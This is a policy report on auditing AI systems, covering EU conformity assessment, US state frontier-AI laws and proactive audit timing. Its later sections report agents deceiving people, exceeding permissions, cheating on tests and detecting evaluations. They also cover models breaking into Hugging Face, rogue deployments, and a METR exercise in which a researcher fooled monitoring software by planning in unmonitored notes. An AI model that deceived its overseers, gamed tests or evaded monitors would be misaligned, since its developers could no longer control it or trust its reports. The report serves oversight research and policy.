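The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are closer to a product standard. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to have a quality management system. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system.

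Under Annex VI, the provider assesses its own compliance. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the procedure in four short points. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Annex VI doesn't require the checkers to be independent of the people who built the system, so the result can be a self-assessment rather than an internal audit.

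Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do these assessments. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also ask for access to the model, including the parameters, but only after it has tried every other reasonable way to verify conformity.

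The notified body then either issues a certificate or refuses one, giving detailed reasons for a refusal. If the training data is the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before reapplying. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, may visit the premises where the provider develops the system, and may run further tests. The provider must also report planned changes that could affect compliance.

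This is a much stronger check than Annex VI, but few of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III can undergo it. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice to use internal control, with no notified body. Notified bodies therefore do not evaluate hiring systems under Article 43, contrary to what Verma and colleagues write. The Commission can later make these systems subject to Annex VII, and must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to assess them.

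Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception on that list. Their providers may choose either route if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. A provider must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of the standards, or if the standards don't exist and the Commission hasn't written substitutes. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

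Some products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, already have their own EU safety laws. AI in these products follows the procedure in those laws, with the AI requirements added. In some of these sectors, the manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment only if it has applied standards that also cover all the AI requirements.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exception is practical because nobody could reassess a system every time it updates itself, but how much it exempts depends on how broadly the provider described the changes in advance.

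### Harmonised standards and the 2026 delay

The AI Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards should supply the technical detail. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

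The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the later one in a revised request from June 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development.

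The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It gives providers a recognised way to comply with Article 17, but because it is a management-system standard, it settles little about how accurate or fair a system has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in announcing that "This standard changes everything." The standard also doesn't seem enough to let a biometric provider choose internal control, because that choice depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as data and accuracy.

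Europe needed a new standard for quality management because ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the AI Act. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include the possibility of losing a customer, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

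The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly.

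The new dates also affect older systems. A hiring tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that launches in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design could therefore avoid the conformity assessment.

### One recruitment tool, two assessments

Suppose a software vendor sells a hiring tool like the bank's to employers across the EU, and the high-risk rules now apply. The vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has completed the Annex VI procedure. Its internal policy requires a bias test before each release and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the selection rates of men and women. In the latest test, the tool advanced 20% of men and 15% of women.

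The certification auditor finds that the vendor followed its policy, because the gap of 5 points is within the limit of 10. The same figures fail the US four-fifths rule, as the bank's did, but the vendor's management system doesn't include that rule and the auditor has no authority to add it.

The vendor's own staff carry out the Annex VI assessment. The AI Act requires them to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable measures against those biases, so they can't dismiss the gap just because it is within company policy. But the Act sets no numerical limit, so they could conclude in good faith that the tool is acceptable, and no outsider has to agree before it goes on sale.

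| Fault | ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit | Annex VI self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor skipped its bias test before the March release | Finds it if the auditor samples that release | Should find it, because the documentation lacks a test result |
| The tool advances women at three-quarters of the rate for men | Records conformity, because the gap is within the vendor's limit | Staff must consider it, but decide for themselves whether it is acceptable |
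| The online form drops the box for explaining a career break | Misses it, unless the vendor's procedure includes testing the form and the model together | Misses it if staff only read documents; may find it if they test the whole product |
| The tool keeps no logs | Finds it if the vendor adopted the control on logging | Should find it, because the Act requires logs |
| Recruiters at the bank reject applicants without reading their files | Misses it, because the bank is outside the vendor's management system | Misses it, because the assessment covers the tool's design and not the bank's conduct |

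Even together, the two assessments don't provide an independent check of the tool. The certification audit has an outsider check the vendor against criteria that the vendor largely chose, while the Annex VI procedure has the vendor do its own checking against criteria set by law. A notified body is an outside assessor that can test the product against legal criteria, but the AI Act doesn't use notified bodies for hiring tools. New York's Local Law 144 is much narrower, but it requires an independent auditor to calculate the selection rates.

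### The case for external standards

External criteria let people compare companies. An employer choosing between two hiring tools learns little from the fact that each vendor met its own policy. If both vendors measured selection rates in the same way, the employer could compare the results. Kim and colleagues list comparability, consistent expectations and shared best practices as advantages of a standardised assessment over one-off audits. ISO/IEC 42001 is less useful for comparison than its name suggests, because two certified companies may have different scopes, controls and limits.

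A company can't rewrite an external standard that becomes inconvenient, as it can with its own safety policy. A harmonised standard changes only if JTC 21 reaches a consensus and the Commission reviews the result. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

Governments can still relax the rules, as they did when the Omnibus gave providers of hiring tools 16 more months to comply. But the delay required a public amendment, which companies could not pass themselves.

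### Slow, private and sometimes vague

The consensus that makes these standards strong also makes them slow to produce. The first harmonised standard took effect 41 months after the Commission's request in May 2023. At a rate of one major AI model about every 110 days, eleven could be released in that time.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to get standards out sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that gets a positive result at the public "Enquiry" stage can skip the formal vote, with the committee addressing the Enquiry comments in the next version. As a result, a provider could for a while have a presumption of conformity under a standard with faults that commenters had already pointed out. The Commission's review before citation is the main protection against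 this.

Critics also object to who drafts the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, described the bodies that write Europe's AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The Commission replied that technical standards need industry expertise. It also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

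Neither side's figures settle the matter. A headcount doesn't show who wrote the text or who could afford to attend every meeting, and some "independent" experts may have industry clients. The Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission had no official statistics on members' affiliations, and the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct for meetings limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. Some organisations that represent wider interests have a real part in the work. Small Business Standards, for example, runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But the environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

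The Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she wanted the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The case for this is strong because the EU's highest court treats a harmonised standard as part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. The public can then demand to see the final text, but the Commission maintains that this right doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. Someone rejected by a hiring tool may therefore be able to read the standard the vendor followed, but not find out whose employees argued for it.

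Vagueness is the objection that affects auditors most directly. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found that one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Under the Commission's checklist for these reviews, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A standard that met these conditions would give an auditor much better criteria than "appropriate" accuracy. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the drafts fail, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

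### A board for audit standards

More detailed standards would go out of date sooner. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that fixed standards are therefore the wrong tool for AI and can even do harm. Within a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then gained the ability to interpret and create images. An audit standard for the original product would not have covered the later versions.

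A model can also become more dangerous without changing. Developers had assumed that text-only models could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a model to carry out such projects, and no internal audit had tested for this. Publishing an exact test can also put its questions into a model's training data, so the model may pass without having the property the test was meant to measure.

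Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would keep revising the standards for auditing AI, which they distinguish from standards for AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets auditing standards for one kind of certificate, but the board's task would be much wider. It would promote audits of the whole development process, including the training data. For example, developers might predict a model's capabilities before training it and compare those predictions with the results. The board would also try to change the industry's safety culture, and would let auditors use judgement instead of following a fixed procedure.

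The proposal draws on aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines, where independent bodies maintain public standards. In US aviation, for instance, assessments of safety culture include asking employees how they perceive it. These are reasonable models, but they don't show that a board would work for AI. Manheim and colleagues warn that industries have captured standards and regulators in other fields. An AI board would need people who understand the technology, and many of them work for the companies it would affect. JTC 21 has the same difficulty, and creating a new institution doesn't remove it.

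If the criteria change every few months, two audits from the same year may not be comparable, and comparability was one of the main reasons for having an external standard. Keeping the required outcome stable and letting the board update only the tests could reduce this problem.

How much a board would help depends on what it covers. US authorities adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, and an auditor can still apply it to a hiring tool today because the calculation doesn't depend on how the tool works. Tests of dangerous capabilities become outdated much faster because models become too capable for them. Somebody has to keep writing new ones, and at present developers write most of them.

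## What happens when the law holds a company to its own framework?

Developers write most of the tests for dangerous capabilities, so some legislatures have let them write the criteria too. Each company drafts its own safety framework, and the law requires the company to publish and follow it.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before the model is launched. If the developer skips the test, it risks some bad press, but a law that holds it to its framework also lets a state attorney general take it to court. The attorney general still can't act against a competitor that skips the same test if the competitor's framework never mentioned outside testing.

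### California's SB 53

California passed the first state law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

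SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover harms such as bias in a hiring tool. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

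A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. It must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews the tests and protections before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its security against model theft, its response to safety incidents, its internal governance, and the risks from models that only employees use. Finally, it must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and how it updates the framework.

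SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to commit to on each. The company has to explain how it sets thresholds, but it chooses where to set them. It also has to address the use of outside assessors, though the law doesn't require it to hire any.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. For models in internal use, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public can't see them.

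Companies may still rewrite their criteria. A large developer could lower a threshold shortly before a launch, but it must publish the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

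Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. SB 53 does not require outside audits, and it relies largely on employees to alert the attorney general to violations. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

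Anthropic left its weapons classifiers off its contractors' chats until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. Whether that violated the duty to follow its framework depends on what Anthropic had promised under the law. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document that SB 53 doesn't require it to follow. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents, though a company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

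### The audits that California and New York dropped

An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits it. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and meant that assessments of internal models would no longer be public.

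Similarly, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

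Unlike California, New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the state every two years and help pay for the office. The department can make rules, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It can therefore respond to a vague framework by requiring more detail, without waiting for the legislature.

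Illinois became the first state to keep the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance except for the audit provisions. But the laws start at different times, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that in Illinois even the duty to have a framework begins a year after the law takes effect.

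| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

A company that first qualifies as a large developer after the Illinois start date gets 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the terms of the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the audit fee is presumably allowed. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Professional bodies spent decades writing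 such standards for financial audits, but no agreed equivalent exists for dangerous AI capabilities, so two auditors in 2028 could use very different methods and both claim to have followed best practice.

Law firms also describe the audit's purpose differently. Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements, while Crowell & Moring describes one that examines model risks and mitigations. If the audit covers only compliance, it will resemble the procedural review that Anthropic already commissions. An auditor who examined risks and mitigations could test whether the classifiers stop an attacker. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly treats the law as part of a broader shift from transparency to independent verification, but it matters a great deal which claims the auditor verifies.

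California and Virginia are working on the supply of auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, describes the new laws. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. California will therefore have registered auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them, although the developers will need auditors to comply with Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three frontier laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states.

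### The EU Code of Practice

The EU takes a similar approach to the most capable general-purpose models but gives the regulator a bigger role. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments.

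Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As in California, the company writes the framework, sets its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the Code restricts its choices more. Every signatory must deal with four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must build in a safety margin, and it may not go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable. It must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe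 or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators don't audit whether the company has followed its framework.

The Code and California's law also differ in who receives information. A signatory to the Code gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model, but has to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, companies publish the framework itself, and officials receive little else besides incident reports and the summaries on internal models. A company that makes a vague promise is therefore more likely to face public embarrassment in California and questions from a regulator in Europe.

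### The White House accord

No US federal law holds an AI company to its own framework. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start".

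Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in detail. They consist of four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
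2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. It would be a real change for many developers, since Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking compliance with developers' safety frameworks. The board committee is probably the most valuable part, because it lets auditors report a bad finding without going through the chief executive. The internal team's job is more awkward, because the accord makes it responsible for both checking the controls and getting them fixed.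 Internal auditors normally leave repairs to management so that they can judge them afterwards.

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a classifier to block 90% of requests for help with weapons, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. This check does not cover whether the other 10% should get through.

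The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

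The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. Starting early lets the auditor negotiate access and warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to judge its own work. This sequence also lets a company choose its auditor, and perhaps agree on the scope of the work, before it commits to anything measurable.

The accord doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm that designed a developer's controls could later audit them. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Starting in 2028, the Illinois ban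 on financial interests will close part of it for developers covered by that law.

State law could also make parts of the accord enforceable. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If a company copies the four layers into its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general can enforce them.

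### Bills in Congress

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act is the federal bill most directly concerned with independent audits. The version before the House of Representatives in September 2026 would have required the largest AI companies to submit their models to such audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill that month. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

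It had not become law by early December. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further than an audit by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would survive. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. The accord's only statement on legislation is that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law over time.

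### The reward for promising little

Suppose two developers test whether their new models help with biological weapons. In its framework, Developer A has committed not to release a model that gives dangerous help in more than 1% of test attempts. Developer B has committed to consider test results "as appropriate". Both models give dangerous help in 3% of attempts, and both developers release them. Developer A has broken its framework and could have to pay up to $1 million in California. Developer B has complied with its framework because it considered the results.

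The law therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording was already common in 2025, before any of these laws took effect. A company's lawyers now have another reason to add it. If the Illinois audit covers only compliance, it wouldn't catch Developer B either. An auditor could refuse to give an opinion on a loose criterion such as "as appropriate", but the company would be paying for the audit and writing the public summary.

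There are some limits to how little a company can promise. Developer B has to address all ten subjects in public, and can't claim to have a strict threshold when it has none. Customers, journalists and employees can compare its framework with Developer A's. That comparison may shame a company that depends on a reputation for caution, but it won't have much effect on other companies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes the best case for accepting this weakness for now. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government can then verify their claims and write better rules later. On this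 view, even Developer B's empty promise is useful, because legislators can learn from it where they need to set a minimum.

Some of the report's contributors have a stake in its subject. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California policy report that first proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the state office that receives the disclosures, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties are a reason to check the argument against what has happened so far, though they don't make it wrong.

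Published frameworks can supply evidence for a minimum standard. A legislator could turn the best governance commitments that Stelling and colleagues found into requirements, and at least one company would already have accepted each one. The study used frameworks that companies published voluntarily, and compulsory publication should give researchers more to compare.

It is harder to show that disclosure leads to stricter law. Legislators in California and New York had proposed audits before any company published a framework under California's SB 53. Illinois required audits only nine months after SB 53 passed, which fits the predicted move from disclosure to verification but doesn't show that anyone had learned from the disclosures. There is little evidence from California yet. The state's first anonymised report on safety incidents, and its first recommendations on whether to update the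 law's definitions, are due by 1 January 2027.

The "verify" half of SB 53 is also weak. Companies write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives, and the law does not provide for routine inspections. If two developers report that their models passed different tests, officials can't tell which model is safer. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

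The objection is therefore right about current laws, and the reply is a forecast of how legislators and regulators will use the disclosures. New York is the most likely place for that forecast to be tested soon, because its regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law. If the regulator required every large developer to report how often its model gives dangerous help, and how high that rate would have to be for the developer to cancel a launch, Developer B would have to set a numerical threshold.

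## What can a proactive audit find, and what does it miss?

A developer that sets a numerical threshold still has to measure its model against that threshold, and the result depends partly on when it measures. Before training, there is no model to test. After release, there may be millions of records of real use, but any harm they document has already happened.

### Five points for an audit

A proactive audit can take place at any of five points, and a careful company would use more than one.

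| Point | Evidence available | Decisions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Plans, intended uses, data sources, experience with earlier models | Whether to build the system, what data to use, what will count as failure |
| Training | Training data and records, tests of unfinished versions | Whether to change the data or method, pause, or stop |
| Before internal use | Tests of a working model, plans for access and monitoring | Which employees may use it, and what it may do on its own |
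| Before release | Larger tests, experience of internal use, finished safeguards | Whether to release, restrict, delay or cancel |
| During deployment | Records of real use, complaints, alerts | Whether to repair, restrict or withdraw the system |

Auditors get better evidence as a project goes on, but problems become harder to fix. Suppose an auditor of the bank's hiring tool learns at the design stage that nobody plans to log whether a recruiter opened each file. The bank can easily add the log at that point. If the auditor learns this a year after launch, the bank can log future applications but can't reconstruct what happened to the old ones.

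Training an AI model produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, so developers can begin testing long before the final version exists. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists OpenAI's checks as fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. These checks are evaluations and do not amount to an audit by themselves.

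Outsiders often take part in audits before release. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work: independent tests in areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and experts trying the model on tasks from their field. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system read the model's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating on tests, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The same review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A tester who saw only the final answers would have struggled to establish either point.

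Even a good result at this stage has limited scope. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has described independent evaluations as a "snapshot" of a system and judged the science too immature for such evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

### Models at work before release

A check before public release comes too late for anything the model has already done inside the company. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter, points out that agents with broad permissions already work on the research and infrastructure that will produce the next models. A mistake or act of sabotage in that work could affect those models.

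An audit scheme that started only with a public release would not cover models that never have one, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Protections may also be weaker inside the company. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Anthropic left contractor chats outside its weapons classifiers, a documented gap that a test of the public product would miss.

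Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, to do harm during training or internal tests. This kind of harm had already occurred the week before the article appeared, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing.

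One response is to make companies wait before using new models internally. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, the numbers set during training. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

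The hash would give the auditor firm evidence of which model the company tested and when. But the wait wouldn't prevent harm during the tests, and the developer could continue training the checkpoint during it. The rule would also apply only to model families that are substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The 90-day delay would take up most of the roughly 110 days between major releases, so a developer would have a strong reason to argue that its new model wasn't substantially more capable.

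### METR's pilot at four companies

An auditor can avoid having to decide which release matters by examining a company over a period. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without any human approving or knowing about it.

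Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared unpublished information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with each company on what METR could disclose. It then published a joint report that the companies had no right to veto.

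METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

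To test opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but planned in notes that the software couldn't see. If the software had covered those notes, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the most advanced models would find it very hard to beat the software, because they still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks.

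Overall, METR judged that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing models alone, because the conclusion also depends on each company's monitoring.

The pilot covered only agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, according to METR's announcement, which backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces. That scope excludes customers who use a released model to build a weapon, as well as unintended errors such as a biased hiring score. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whose monitoring was weakest. Nor can they know whether a fifth company started and dropped out, because participants could withdraw silently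 before approving any disclosures. Since METR was estimating a risk rather than checking compliance with written requirements, the pilot was closer to a very broad evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense.

The audit's findings aged quickly. METR published them on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed, and expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust rogue deployments in the coming months.

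### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Proactive audits rely heavily on tests, and the best possible result of a test is that nothing goes wrong. Doctors have long had to interpret results like this. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983, so that they don't assume an operation is safe just because none of their patients has had a complication.

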